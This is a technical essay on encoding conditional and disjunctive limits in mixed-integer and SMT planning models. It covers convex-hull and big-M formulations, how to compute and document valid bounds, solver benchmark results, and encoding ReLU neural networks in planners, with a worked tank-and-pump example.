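Some rules offer a choice between several sets of limits. The convex-hull formulation gives each option a gate and its own copy of every variable that the option restricts. For the vibrating pump, which must run at 5 or below or between 20 and 40, it is:

x = v₁ + v₂
0 ≤ v₁ ≤ 5p
20q ≤ v₂ ≤ 40q
p + q = 1

With p = 1 and q = 0, the third line forces v₂ to zero, so x equals v₁ and is at most 5. With q = 1, v₁ is zero and x lies between 20 and 40.

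*Exact Hull Reformulation for Quadratically Constrained Generalized Disjunctive Programs* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2025) gives the general formula. If option i imposes A·x ≤ b, its copy vᵢ must satisfy A·vᵢ ≤ b·yᵢ and L·yᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ U·yᵢ, where L and U are the variable's lower and upper bounds. The bounds must be finite because they force the copy for an unselected option to zero.

Without these bounds, the planner can break the limit. If the modeller leaves out v₂ ≤ 40q, the planner can set p = 1, q = 0, v₁ = 5 and v₂ = 7. The flow is then 12, inside the forbidden band, even though the gates are set to the low range. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Loopless Flux Distributions in Metabolic Networks* (Troppens, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) gives a hull formula with no bounds on the copies. As printed, its gates would restrict nothing. A software package generated the version used in the experiments,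 so the omission may affect only the printed formula.

The benefit of the extra variables is a tighter relaxation. If the limits within each option are convex, the relaxation of the rule is the smallest convex region that contains all the options. For the two-range rule this gains nothing, since the big-M version with its smallest valid constants already allows exactly the same fractional plans. With three options there can be a difference. Suppose the site offers three authorisations:

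| Authorisation | Highest flow | Cost per hour | Best profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Standard | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Full | 40 | 100 | 20 |

Let a, b and c be their gates, exactly one of which must equal 1. The big-M version with the smallest valid constants is x ≤ 5 + 35(1 − a), x ≤ 20 + 20(1 − b) and x ≤ 40. Its relaxation combines 4/11 of the free authorisation with 7/11 of the standard one, which allows a flow of about 27 and a profit of 50. In the hull version, the same mixture allows a flow of only 14.5. The relaxed profit in the hull version is at most a weighted average of 15, 10 and 20, so the solver finds the correct answer of 20 without branching.

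The drawback is a larger model. *Strong mixed-integer formulations for the floor layout problem* (Huchette, Dey and Vielma, 2018) deals with rectangles that must not overlap, which is a four-way "or" like the robot's obstacle. For each pair of rectangles, the big-M version needs four gates and no extra continuous variables, and is about a quarter of the size of the hull version. Huchette and colleagues note that the big-M version's smaller size can make up for its weaker relaxation.

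When an option imposes a curved limit such as x² ≤ 400, the hull formula becomes v²/y ≤ 400y, which is undefined at y = 0. The usual fix is to adjust the denominator by a small number, which slightly enlarges the relaxation. Gusev and Bernal Neira instead multiply both sides by y, which gives v² ≤ 400y². The two forms allow the same plans at y = 0 because the bounds force v to zero there. Solvers may not recognise the new inequality as convex, so for convex limits Gusev and Bernal Neira also give a version with an extra variable t ≥ 0, in which v² ≤ t·y and t ≤ 400y. Gurobi and the open-source solver SCIP can recognise this form.

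### Multiplying a quantity by a gate

A limit may apply to a quantity that counts only when a gate is on. Suppose each of two pumps has a valve that sends its flow to tank A when z = 1 and to tank B when z = 0. Tank A can take 30 litres an hour, so the rule is z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ ≤ 30. This isn't linear, because it multiplies variables. The modeller can replace each product with a new variable w and four linear limits:

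0 ≤ w ≤ 40z
x − 40(1 − z) ≤ w ≤ x

The first line makes w zero when z = 0, and the second makes w equal to x when z = 1. The rule for tank A is then w₁ + w₂ ≤ 30. The 40 is the upper bound on the flow. Replacing it with 20, for example, would cap the flow at 20 with the valve in either position.

Leaving out x − 40(1 − z) ≤ w creates a worse fault. The planner can then open both valves to tank A, run both pumps at 40 and set w₁ and w₂ to zero. The tank receives 80 litres an hour, but the recorded flow is zero. The limit w ≤ x doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the planner from recording too much flow.

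In Gurobi, the modeller can write the product directly. According to Gurobi, presolve can always convert a constraint to a convex form if every product in it contains a 0/1 variable.

Another option is to multiply the whole limit by its gate. The maintenance rule becomes m(x − 5) ≤ 0, which is correct for m = 0 and m = 1 and contains neither an M nor a bound. But in the relaxation, the flow must be at most 5 for any m above zero, however small, and the limit vanishes when m is exactly zero. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that this form gives the solver no useful convex relaxation, so the solver has to construct one itself.

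### Satisfiability modulo theories

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) lets the modeller write logical conditions directly. Le, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Petri Net Relaxation for Infeasibility Explanation and Sequential Task Planning*, describe it as true/false logic extended with rules for other domains, including linear arithmetic. The modeller writes the maintenance rule as "if m, then x ≤ 5" and the vibration rule as "x ≤ 5 or x ≥ 20".

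The solver treats each inequality as a statement that may be true or false. A search chooses truth values that satisfy the logic, and an arithmetic routine checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. If the search makes both m and x ≥ 20 true, the maintenance rule also makes x ≤ 5 true. The arithmetic routine finds that no flow satisfies both inequalities, and the search records the conflict so that it doesn't try the two together again. A conditional limit that doesn't apply never reaches the arithmetic routine, so the encoding needs no constant to switch it off.

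SMT solvers for linear arithmetic normally calculate with exact fractions and accept strict inequalities such as P < 6. The rule "m is true exactly when P ≥ 6" therefore needs no margin, and an on/off variable can't be slightly on.

This makes SMT well suited to safety checks. To check the downstream pipe that can take only 30 litres an hour, the engineer adds x > 30 to the site's rules and asks the solver whether any plan satisfies them all. The solver would return one, such as a plan with a flow of 40. If it reported that no such plan existed, that would prove that no plan allowed by the rules could exceed the pipe's limit, provided the rules and the solver were correct. Many solvers also let the engineer add a condition, check it and remove it, as Le and colleagues explain, so one model can be used to check many hazards.

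Optimisation is harder because a basic SMT solver determines whether a plan exists, not which plan is best. To find the best profit for the pump, the engineer can ask for a plan that earns at least 10, which exists, then one that earns at least 30, which doesn't, and keep narrowing the range until it reaches 20. Some SMT solvers automate this. But the basic search has no linear relaxation to show early that no plan can earn more than 20. On a problem with many quantities and plans that earn similar profits, I expect a MILP solver to be much faster.

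Le and colleagues report that the two kinds of solver sometimes perform substantially differently, which they consider a reason to support both. They also found that, with current solvers, a plain step-by-step encoding of their planning problems was impractical beyond small problems. A rule such as "at most one of these actions" makes an encoding larger because it needs a separate clause for every pair of actions, so ten pumps would need 45 clauses. Some newer SMT solvers accept the rule as a single sum.

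### Measured comparisons

Troppens and colleagues compare the encodings on the task of predicting the rates of chemical reactions in a cell, subject to a law of thermodynamics that forbids reactions from running in a closed loop. Each internal reaction must either run forwards with a fall in energy or backwards with a rise, so each one needs a gate. The test set contained 107 metabolic models, the largest with 10,600 reactions. All runs used SCIP with a 30-minute limit.

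| Method | Solved to optimality | Average time (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, solved directly | 33% | 517 s |
| Indicator, solved directly | 17% | 829 s |
| Big-M with Benders cuts | 93% | 58 s |
| Indicator with Benders cuts | 93% | 227 s |

The convex-hull version solved fewer models than big-M, which Troppens and colleagues attribute to its extra variables and constraints. With the indicator version, SCIP had numerical trouble and reported two of the models as infeasible, although it found an optimal solution for one of them with big-M.

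The two encodings may not describe quite the same problem. The big-M version takes its constant from the largest bound on a reaction rate, but it also uses that constant to limit the energy differences, which the indicator version does not limit. The big-M version could therefore exclude some legitimate solutions.

Changing the algorithm had a larger effect than changing the encoding. In the Benders method, one problem chooses the reaction rates and gates, and a second checks whether any energies fit those gates. If none do, the method finds a small set of conflicting gate values and adds a constraint, called a cut, that forbids the combination. This resembles how an SMT solver learns from conflicts. Because the gates are fixed numbers in the second problem, each limit is either present or absent and needs no M. The Benders method was slower on the models that big-M solved directly within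 10 seconds, averaging 7 seconds compared with 1 for the direct method. Only one configuration of any method solved any of the 11 larger yeast models, and it solved just one.

Gusev and Bernal Neira tested curved limits with three solvers and a limit of five minutes. One of their benchmarks assigns points to clusters so that the total squared distance to the cluster centres is as small as possible. The number of instances solved correctly, out of 96, was:

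| Form | Gurobi | BARON | SCIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 76 | 83 | 69 |
| Limit multiplied by its gate | 28 | 59 | 53 |
| Hull, approximate | 26 | 27 | 7 |
| Hull, exact (general form) | 69 | 35 | 45 |
| Hull, exact (convex form) | 66 | 61 | 42 |

Big-M did best with every solver, but the study was designed to compare the hull versions with each other and included big-M only for context, with untuned constants. But the points in this benchmark had coordinates between −1 and 1, which probably kept the automatic constants small, so the result might not carry over to a model with loose bounds. On a chemical reactor design problem, both the approximate and the exact hull versions were substantially faster than big-M in SCIP.

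The approximate hull version also produced wrong answers. In 66 of the 96 clustering runs, BARON either falsely reported infeasibility or reported a suboptimal solution as optimal. In a separate minimisation test, Gurobi reported −1.209 as the proven optimum when −1.504 was possible. Such an error could hide a danger in a safety check, even though the encoding is exact when the gates are whole numbers.

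### Choosing an encoding

Software makers' advice fits these results. Gurobi recommends indicator or SOS constraints to avoid large constants, and its *Dealing with big-M constraints* adds that they may give more accurate solutions, though they often take more computation. *Indicator Constraints*, from the modelling-system maker AIMMS, advises against indicators where big-M causes no trouble. In Gurobi's support thread *Complementary Slackness*, a user who had found no workable M was told that an indicator would remove the need to choose one but probably wouldn't solve the problem.

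For a hard limit, I would start with an indicator constraint and declare bounds on every physical quantity. The solver can then use big-M where the bounds are tight, and a missing upper bound makes the planner slow instead of unsafe.

| Encoding | Bound it needs | If the upper bound is missing | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written big-M | A valid M for each limit | The modeller has to guess M | Tight bounds that rarely change, and speed matters |
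| Indicator constraint | None for correctness, finite bounds for speed | The solver branches, or the modelling software needs a default M | Most conditional limits |
| SOS1 set | None for correctness, finite bounds for speed | The solver branches | At most one of several quantities may be non-zero |
| Semi-continuous variable | The cap itself | The cap disappears | A minimum running level with no fixed cost |
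| Convex hull | Finite bounds on every copied variable | An unselected copy can stay non-zero and defeat the limit | A few options with few variables, where big-M gives a weak relaxation |
| Linearised product | Finite bounds on the quantity | The modeller can't write the formula | A quantity that counts towards a limit only when a gate is on |
| SMT | None | No effect on the logic | Yes/no safety checks, or rules with much logic and little optimisation |

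## Computing a bound that is large enough

Most of these encodings need an upper bound on some quantity. For the pump, that bound was its known cap of 40, but often nobody knows the figure in advance. Suppose the pump fills a tank that holds 250 litres. The tank starts at 50 litres, gains between 0 and 40 an hour from the pump and loses between 10 and 30 an hour to its users. Under a site rule, if the alarm is on, the level after six hours must be at most 80. Let L be that final level, and let g be 1 when the alarm is on. The constraint is

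L ≤ 80 + M(1 − g)

To choose M, the modeller has to find out how high L can go when the alarm is off.

### What the constant has to cover

As with the maintenance limit, M must be at least the largest amount by which a plan that satisfies every other constraint can exceed the switched-off limit. *Learning-Assisted Optimization for Transmission Switching* (Pineda, Morales and Jiménez-Cordero, 2023) states this requirement for a planner that switches power lines on and off to meet demand cheaply. While a line is connected, its flow is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. The planner must switch this equation off when it disconnects the line, so M must cover the largest angle difference that can arise without the line.

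Pineda and colleagues cite a proof that finding this maximum exactly is as hard as solving the original planning problem. Modellers therefore usually settle for an upper bound, and spend more effort if they need a tighter one. If disconnecting lines can split the network into separate parts, the maximum can be infinite, and then no M is valid.

### Physical limits and interval arithmetic

The quickest bound to compute comes from a physical limit. The tank holds 250 litres, so M = 250 − 80 = 170 is valid as long as the tank can't overflow. An engineer checking for overflow can't use this bound, because overflow can't occur in a model that caps the level at 250 litres.

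Some physical limits have to be derived. In the power network, each line's capacity limits the angle difference between its ends. Along a path of lines that the planner can't disconnect, the sum of these limits bounds the angle difference between the path's ends. Every such path gives a valid constant, and a standard algorithm quickly finds the path with the smallest one. Even that constant can be far too large. In tests by Pineda and colleagues on a network with 69 switchable lines, a planner using these constants failed to prove optimality within an hour on 12 of 500 instances. They attribute the failures to the size of the constants.

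Interval arithmetic replaces each quantity with its range and combines the worst ends. For the tank, the worst case is the highest gain and the lowest loss in every hour:

50 + 6 × 40 − 6 × 10 = 230

This gives M = 150. Pyomo, an open-source modelling library, does the same calculation for linear constraints when the user supplies no constant. The calculation takes almost no time but treats each quantity separately. If the site also limits total dosing to 120 litres over the six hours, interval arithmetic still gives 230, even though reaching that value would require 240 litres.

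### A linear program for each bound

A linear program can take the total into account. Let x₁ to x₆ be the hourly doses and u₁ to u₆ the hourly losses. The problem is

maximise L = 50 + (x₁ + … + x₆) − (u₁ + … + u₆)
subject to 0 ≤ xₜ ≤ 40, 10 ≤ uₜ ≤ 30, x₁ + … + x₆ ≤ 120

The best it can do is 50 + 120 − 60 = 110, so M falls to 30.

| Method | Highest final level | M |
|---|---|---|
| Tank's capacity | 250 | 170 |
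| Interval arithmetic | 230 | 150 |
| Linear program with the dosing total | 110 | 30 |

All three constants allow the same plans, but their relaxations differ. When the final level is 110, the relaxed gate g can be as high as 0.8 with M = 150 but must be 0 with M = 30.

The modeller must remove the alarm constraint before solving this problem. If the constraint remains with a mistaken M of 20, the linear program can't raise the level above 100. The calculation then gives M = 100 − 80 = 20, which makes the mistaken value seem correct.

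If the alarm rule applied to the level at the end of every hour, each hour would need its own constant:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level, interval arithmetic | 80 | 110 | 140 | 170 | 200 | 230 |
| Highest level, linear program | 80 | 110 | 140 | 130 | 120 | 110 |
| Smallest valid M | 0 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The level can peak at 140 if the pump delivers all 120 litres in the first three hours. This plan is legal when the alarm is off, but using the final hour's constant of 30 for every hour would rule it out.

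Constants can also differ according to which alternative the planner selects. One of Pyomo's conversion tools solves a separate problem for each combination of a limit and an alternative. Take the site that offers a free, a standard and a full authorisation, with gates a, b and c and caps of 5, 20 and 40. The planner may exceed the free authorisation's limit of 5 by 15 if it buys the standard one and by 35 if it buys the full one. Since exactly one gate equals 1, the limits combine into

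x ≤ 5a + 20b + 40c

With a single constant per limit, the fractional mixture allowed a flow of about 27. It now allows only 14.5, which is as tight as the convex-hull version but doesn't require copies of x.

### Tightening bounds with the full model

Optimisation-based bound tightening applies the same idea to every quantity in the model. It minimises and maximises each quantity subject to all the constraints together, so it solves two problems per quantity. The modeller can restrict the gates to integer values in these problems, which gives exact bounds, or let them take fractional values, which is faster.

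The difference can be large. Suppose the 120-litre limit is only implied by a rule that the pump may run in at most three of the six hours. The model contains xₜ ≤ 100yₜ and xₜ ≤ 40 for each hour, and y₁ + … + y₆ ≤ 3. When each gate yₜ must be 0 or 1, the pump can deliver 40 litres in each of three hours, and the highest final level is 110. When the gates can take any value between 0 and 1, the solver can set every yₜ to 0.4, run the pump at 40 for all six hours and reach 230. If the modeller replaces the 100 with 40, the highest final level in the relaxed problem is also 110.

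*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024), which covers a related checking problem, notes that relaxed bounds may be large overestimates when the model uses big-M constraints. However, exact bounds aren't always worth the extra computation. In tests on polynomial problems, *An extension of an RLT-based solver to MINLP polynomial problems* (2024) found that requiring integer variables to stay integers during tightening increased the tightening time by 112% and made the later search only slightly smaller. Exact bounds may be more worthwhile for a constant that the planner will use thousands of times, since the modeller calculates it only once.

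Repeating the procedure can help, because a tighter bound on one quantity tightens the relaxation, which may tighten other bounds. *Proving Global Optimality of ACOPF Solutions* (2019) describes repeating this until the bounds stop changing. For water networks, *Polyhedral Relaxations for Optimal Pump Scheduling of Potable Water Distribution Networks* (2022) compares five versions of the procedure with different constraints. Each needs more computation than the last and starts from the bounds the previous one found. One version ignores the constraints that link different time steps, so in the earlier tank example it couldn't use the limit on total dosing.

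Solvers also tighten bounds, but a modeller can't rely on them to find the 110. According to *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026), no mixed-integer solver applies the optimisation-based method extensively to all variables. *Bound tightening in lifted formulations* (2025) reports that the standard practice is to run it at the start of the search or at selected points, and to use deductions that need less computation everywhere else. Those deductions use one constraint at a time, as *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8* (2023) explains, so they can miss what several constraints imply together.

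### Why a relaxation gives a valid bound and a sample does not

A relaxation allows every legitimate plan, so an M based on its maximum may be larger than necessary but cannot be too small. The modeller can therefore leave out any constraint that makes the bounding problem hard to solve. For example, leaving out the dosing total raises M from 30 to 150, which is still valid.

A sample contains only some of the legitimate plans, so its maximum can be too low. For example, if the highest final level in the site's logs is 95 and the modeller therefore sets M to 15, the planner can no longer reach levels between 95 and 110, although they are legal.

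Pineda and colleagues test constants of this kind, taken from the largest and smallest angle differences in past solutions. They accept the loss of a guarantee in order to gain speed. They warn that the constants may exclude feasible solutions if the past cases aren't representative, and suggest multiplying them by a security factor. For the tank, a factor of 1.5 gives 22.5, which is still too small, and a factor of 2 gives exactly 30. But the modeller can't know that 2 is enough without calculating the maximum.

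The same distinction matters when a solver stops early. Suppose it is maximising the final level in a larger model and stops with a best plan that reaches 104 and a proven upper bound of 118. The upper bound gives a valid M of 38. The best plan gives 24, which is too small if an undiscovered plan reaches 110. Pyomo uses the proven bound by default. For solvers that provide no proven bound, it can use the best plan's value instead, but according to a warning in its documentation, interior feasible points "do not give valid values for M".

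### Bounds that depend on the objective

Some methods make M smaller by excluding plans that are legal but costly. *Tight Big-Ms for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2023) adds an upper limit on cost to the bounding problems, because the plan with the largest angle difference is probably much more expensive than the best plan. *Data-driven Heuristics for DC optimal transmission switching problem* (2021) gives a small example in which the general constant is 6, but a constant of 1 is enough when demand at one point is 2.5 megawatts and one generator is cheaper than the other.

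These constants keep the best plan for the current objective, but they can fail when the objective changes. The vibrating pump had the constraint x ≥ 20 − 20(1 − q), in which the second 20 is a big-M constant that lets the flow fall to zero. Suppose the planner has found a plan with a flow of 35 and a profit of 5. Any plan at least as good must have a flow of at least 35, so the modeller can replace the big-M constant with 0, and the best plan is still a flow of 40.

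If the value of a litre then falls from 3 to 2, the planner should leave the pump off, because 40 litres earn only 80 and the authorisation costs 100. But the constraint has become x ≥ 20 for either value of q, so the planner runs the pump at 40 and loses 20 an hour.

Such a constant is also unsuitable for safety checks, which have to include bad plans. For example, an engineer checking whether the supply could stop would find no plan with the pump off. For a hard limit, the modeller should therefore leave the objective out of the bounding problem unless the time saved is worth recalculating M whenever prices change.

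### How a bound goes stale

Suppose the tank starts the next day at 90 litres instead of 50. The highest final level is now 90 + 120 − 60 = 150, so the smallest valid M is 70. If the model still uses the stored value of 30, it excludes every final level above 110, even when the alarm is off.

On a quiet night, when users draw only 10 litres an hour, the planner can then dose 80 litres instead of 120. At 3 a litre, this 40-litre reduction loses 120. If the tank starts at 180 on such a night, the level ends at 120 even without dosing, and the planner reports that no plan exists.

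With the stale constant, a safety check can pass when it should fail. Suppose a tanker will arrive after six hours, and the tank can take the delivery only if its level is then at most 130. An engineer computes the highest possible level at that time, starting from 90. With M = 30 the answer is 110, so the delivery appears safe, but the level could be 150.

Changes that let the level go higher, such as a fuller tank, a higher dosing limit or users who draw less, can invalidate a constant. If the site instead lowers the total dosing limit to 100, the old M of 30 is larger than necessary but still valid.

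Software can also introduce the problem. In Pyomo, a user can temporarily fix a quantity at one value, such as a starting level of 50. By default, Pyomo still calculates M from the quantity's full range. An optional setting treats fixed values as permanent, which gives smaller values of M. According to the documentation, the converted model may no longer be valid if the user later lets the quantity vary again.

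### Planners that solve again with new data

Many planners solve the same problem repeatedly as new measurements arrive. Cauligi and colleagues therefore write M as a function of the data, and allow any upper bound in place of the exact value. For the tank, let S be the starting level, D the limit on total dosing (at most 240) and u the lowest hourly loss. The constant is

M = S + D − 6u − 80

With D = 120 and u = 10, this is S − 20, which gives the values of 30 and 70 found earlier. If the formula gives a negative number, the modeller can use 0. The planner can recalculate M instantly whenever the data change.

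The alternative is to choose one constant that works for a declared range of data. If the starting level is always between 0 and 100, M = 80 covers every case. Before each run, the program that loads the data must check that the starting level and the other data are within their declared ranges, and recalculate M or stop before planning if they aren't. If D may rise to 150 and u may fall to 5, the constant must be 140. A wider range makes the check fail less often but weakens the relaxation on ordinary days.

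Recalculating bounds with a linear program can take a lot of computation. *Improving Search by Utilizing State Information in OPTIC Planners Compilation to LP* (Denenberg, Coles and Long, 2021) describes planners that build a plan action by action. At every state they consider, these planners call a linear-programming solver once to check that the actions fit together in time, and several more times to bound the numeric quantities. Earlier work had found that this can make the search slow and ineffective. Denenberg and colleagues instead read some of the bounds directly from the current state, and report significantly better performance in six planning domains.

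Bounds can also come from the planner's list of actions. Amanda Coles and colleagues had a simple rule for actions that change a quantity by a fixed amount. Suppose the only action that raises the tank's level adds 40 litres and requires a level of at most 60. If the level starts at or below 100, it can never exceed 100, however many hours the plan covers.

*Extracting and Exploiting Bounds of Numeric Variables for Optimal Linear Numeric Planning* (Kuroiwa, Shleyfman and Beck, 2023) extends the rule to actions whose effects depend on other quantities. The method starts with infinite bounds on every quantity. For each action, it calculates the range of values in which the action can occur and the range of values the action can produce. The new bounds are the tightest ranges that include the starting state and all these results. The method then repeats the calculation with the new bounds.

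Each round can only tighten the bounds, and Kuroiwa and colleagues prove that the bounds are valid after any round, so the method can stop early. In one of their examples, the method never finishes. The upper bound on one quantity is 1.9 after three rounds and 1.855 after five, and keeps approaching 20/11, or about 1.818.

In their experiments, ten rounds were always enough for the bounds to settle. This took under a tenth of a second in every domain but one, where some large instances needed up to two minutes. With the bounds, their best planner solved 184 of 416 problems, compared with 177 without them. The bounds can also prove that a task is impossible. If the tank's level can't exceed 100, no plan can reach 120, so the planner doesn't need to search for one. The bounds depend on the starting state, so the planner has to extract them again whenever it starts from a new one.

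### A published derivation, case by case

For some models, a modeller can derive a formula for every constant by hand. Hu, Mao and Wei (2015), in *Energy-efficient Rail Guided Vehicle Routing for Two-Sided Loading/Unloading Automated Freight Handling System*, do this for a vehicle that moves containers along a track in an air-cargo terminal. If the vehicle does task j directly after task i, then j can't start until the vehicle has finished i and travelled to the next station. When the tasks are not consecutive, a big-M constant has to switch this constraint off. It must be at least

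latest finish of i + travel time − earliest start of j

Hu and colleagues work this out separately for pick-ups and deliveries, which gives four cases. If i is a delivery, its latest finish is its deadline. If i is a pick-up, the vehicle must still carry the container to its destination and unload it before the deadline, so the latest finish is the deadline minus the travel and unloading times. The earliest start of j is zero if j is a pick-up, or the opening of its delivery window if j is a delivery.

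Similar reasoning gives the constants for the vehicle's load. A vehicle with room for four units can carry at most three after delivering one, so a constant of 3 is enough when the next task is a pick-up.

The formula for deliveries appears to contain a small error. The delivery window applies to when unloading ends, so the vehicle may start unloading before the window opens. Suppose i has a deadline of minute 100, travel takes 5 minutes, and j has a window that opens at minute 60 and takes 4 minutes to unload. The published formula gives 100 + 5 − 60 = 45. But j may start at minute 56, so the constant must be at least 49. With 45, the model excludes a plan that starts j at minute 56 and finishes i at minute 100, even though the vehicle has 40 minutes between the two tasks. The paper's tests used deadlines without opening times, so the error didn't affect them.

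The derivation gives the reason for each term, so a reader can find such an error. The formulas also suit a planner that solves again as new containers arrive, because it can insert the new deadlines and travel times. This planner solves for eight requests at a time.

### A record for each bound

A constant in a model is just a number, and a reader can't tell from a 30 or an 80 what it assumes. The modeller should therefore keep a short record with each one. For the alarm rule, with one constant for the whole range of starting levels, it might be:

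| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constant | M = 80 in L ≤ 80 + M(1 − g) |
| Source | Linear program without the alarm constraint, highest final level 160 |
| Assumptions | Six hours, pump at most 40 an hour, total dosing at most 120, loss at least 10 an hour, objective not used |
| Range of data | Starting level from 0 to 100 |
| Date | 5 October 2026 |

The planner's run-time check uses the range as its limits. A reviewer can tell from the date which changes to the model came after the calculation. Pyomo keeps part of such a record automatically. It can report the constant for each constraint it converts with this method, and whether the user supplied that constant or Pyomo calculated it, but the modeller has to write down the assumptions. If the site later raises the total dosing limit to 150, the modeller can search the records for that limit and find every constant that needs recalculating.

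## Limits on planners that use a learned model

The tank's level follows from adding and subtracting litres, so the modeller can write an exact formula for it, but for many quantities nobody has one. Suppose the pump doses disinfectant, and the site's limit applies to the concentration at a tap several streets away. That concentration depends on mixing, temperature and the state of the pipes, but the site has years of sensor readings. An engineer can use these to train a neural network that predicts the concentration from the flow, and then write the network into the planner's problem as constraints. The planner can then enforce the limit on the predicted concentration, but this does not guarantee that the real concentration stays within it.

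### Planning with a trained network

Buser Say and colleagues introduced planners of this kind in 2017. In *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models*, Wu, Say and Sanner (2019) first train a network to predict a system's next state from its current state and the chosen action. They then fix the network's weights and write it as linear constraints with gates, using one copy for each time step of the plan. Each copy's predicted state is the input to the next. People still write the objective and the hard limits, such as that a reservoir can't release more water than it holds. After each real step, the planner observes the new state and solves the problem again for the remaining steps.

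These problems quickly become large. *A Unified Framework for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models* (Say, 2021) used networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Every hidden neuron needs a gate at every time step, so a ten-step plan would need 640 gates for the network alone. Given an hour per problem, a MILP solver on its own found plans for about 30% of the reservoir problems and none of the navigation or inventory problems.

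A faster method starts from an initial plan and repeatedly adjusts the actions in the direction that improves the objective. But the version that Wu and colleagues tested enforces only the permitted range of each action, and only for the first step. It ignores the other limits while planning. Say's solver combines the two methods. It uses the fast method, with penalties for broken limits, to predict which neurons will be active. A linear program then keeps each neuron's predicted state fixed and looks for actions that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds none, the solver discards the prediction, so any plan it returns satisfies the hard limits. The combined method found plans for 58 of 64 problems.

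### Encoding one neuron

Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs h = max(0, z). This is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It passes z on if z is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose the engineer's network is a single neuron that predicts the concentration h from the flow x:

z = 2x − 30
h = max(0, z)

The predicted concentration is zero up to a flow of 15, then reaches 20 at a flow of 25 and 50 at a flow of 40.

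The formula max(0, z) isn't linear, but it has only two cases, so one gate y can select between them. Let L and U be valid bounds with L ≤ z ≤ U, where L is negative and U is positive. The encoding is

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ U·y
h ≤ z − L(1 − y)

If y = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z can't be negative. If y = 0, the third line forces h to zero, and since h ≥ z, z can't be positive. At z = 0, y can take either value, but h is 0 in both cases, so this gate needs no margin.

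The third and fourth lines repeat the gated variable and the conditional limit, with U and −L as their big-M constants. When y = 1, the third line should exclude nothing, so U must be at least the largest value of z. When y = 0, the fourth line must still allow h = 0, so L must be at most the smallest value of z. For flows between 0 and 40, z ranges from −30 to 50, and the two lines become h ≤ 50y and h ≤ z + 30(1 − y).

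Leaving out a constraint can allow a forbidden plan. Without h ≥ z, the planner could run the pump at 40, set y = 0 and record a concentration of zero.

The third line of the encoding in Say also has a problem. It is printed as z ≤ M·y, which restricts the neuron's input instead of its output. If y = 0, the output can be anything from 0 to z + M. Suppose the site must keep the concentration at the tap at 10 or more, and M is 50. With the pump off, z is −30, so the encoding allows any concentration up to 20, and a plan with no dosing can count as meeting the requirement. Wu and colleagues print the line correctly as h ≤ M·y, where h is the neuron's output. The software that produced the 58 plans probably used the correct line too, since nearly all of the plans worked in a simulator.

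### A false all-clear

Suppose any concentration above 20 at the tap is harmful. Before the site starts using the pump, a safety engineer asks the solver whether any flow up to the cap of 40 gives a predicted concentration above 20. The correct answer is yes, because every flow above 25 does.

Suppose the modeller guessed U = 20, perhaps because nobody expected the concentration to go higher. The third line is then h ≤ 20y. At a flow of 30, z is 30. If y = 1, h must equal 30 but can be at most 20. If y = 0, h must be zero but also at least 30. Neither value of y works, so the model rules out a flow of 30.

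| Flow x | z | Network's output | Encoding with U = 50 | Encoding with U = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | infeasible |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | infeasible |

The search for a dangerous flow finds none, even though the solver works correctly. If the site relies on this result and lets an operator run the pump at 40, the network predicts a flow of 50, two and a half times the limit. A planner that uses the same faulty encoding never runs the pump above 25, so its plans don't reveal the error.

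Maximising the concentration would have been more informative than a yes/no question. The maximum would have been exactly 20, the same as the modeller's guess, which is a reason to suspect the guess. Another test is to run the trained network at a flow of 30 and fix x at 30 in the MILP. The network returns 30, but the MILP has no solution.

The lower bound can fail in the same way. With L = −10, the encoding excludes every flow below 10, so the planner can't turn the pump off.

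The wrong bounds described so far only removed options, but a wrong bound can also permit a forbidden action if software uses it to simplify the network. If U is zero or less, the neuron is off for every input, so the software can replace h with 0 and delete the gate. If L is zero or more, the neuron is always on, and the software can replace h with z. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, note that programs for checking networks typically merge always-active neurons into the next layer to save time. Suppose the modeller takes U from logs in which the flow never exceeded 15. The neuron then appears always off, and the simplified model predicts a concentration of zero at every flow. A planner with a concentration limit of 20 would therefore run the pump at 40.

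### Passing bounds from layer to layer

In a network with several layers, the modeller usually calculates bounds layer by layer, starting from the input. The range of the flow gives the bounds L and U for each neuron in the first layer. Each neuron's output then lies between max(0, L) and max(0, U), and the modeller uses interval arithmetic to turn these ranges into bounds for the next layer.

Suppose a second neuron lets the network predict a concentration c that levels off:

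h₁ = max(0, 2x − 30)
h₂ = max(0, 2x − 50)
c = h₁ − h₂

The prediction is zero up to a flow of 15 and rises to 20 at a flow of 25. It then stays at 20 because h₁ and h₂ grow at the same rate. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 50 for h₁ and 0 to 30 for h₂, and therefore −30 to 50 for c. But c could reach 50 only if h₁ were at its maximum, which requires a flow of 40, and h₂ were zero, which requires a flow of 25 or less. Interval arithmetic does not account for this conflict, just as it did not account for the limit on the tank's total dosing.

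Optimising c over the encoding does better, at the cost of more computation:

| Method | Lowest c | Highest c |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −30 | 50 |
| Linear program with fractional gates | −11.25 | 31.25 |
| MILP with whole-number gates | 0 | 20 |

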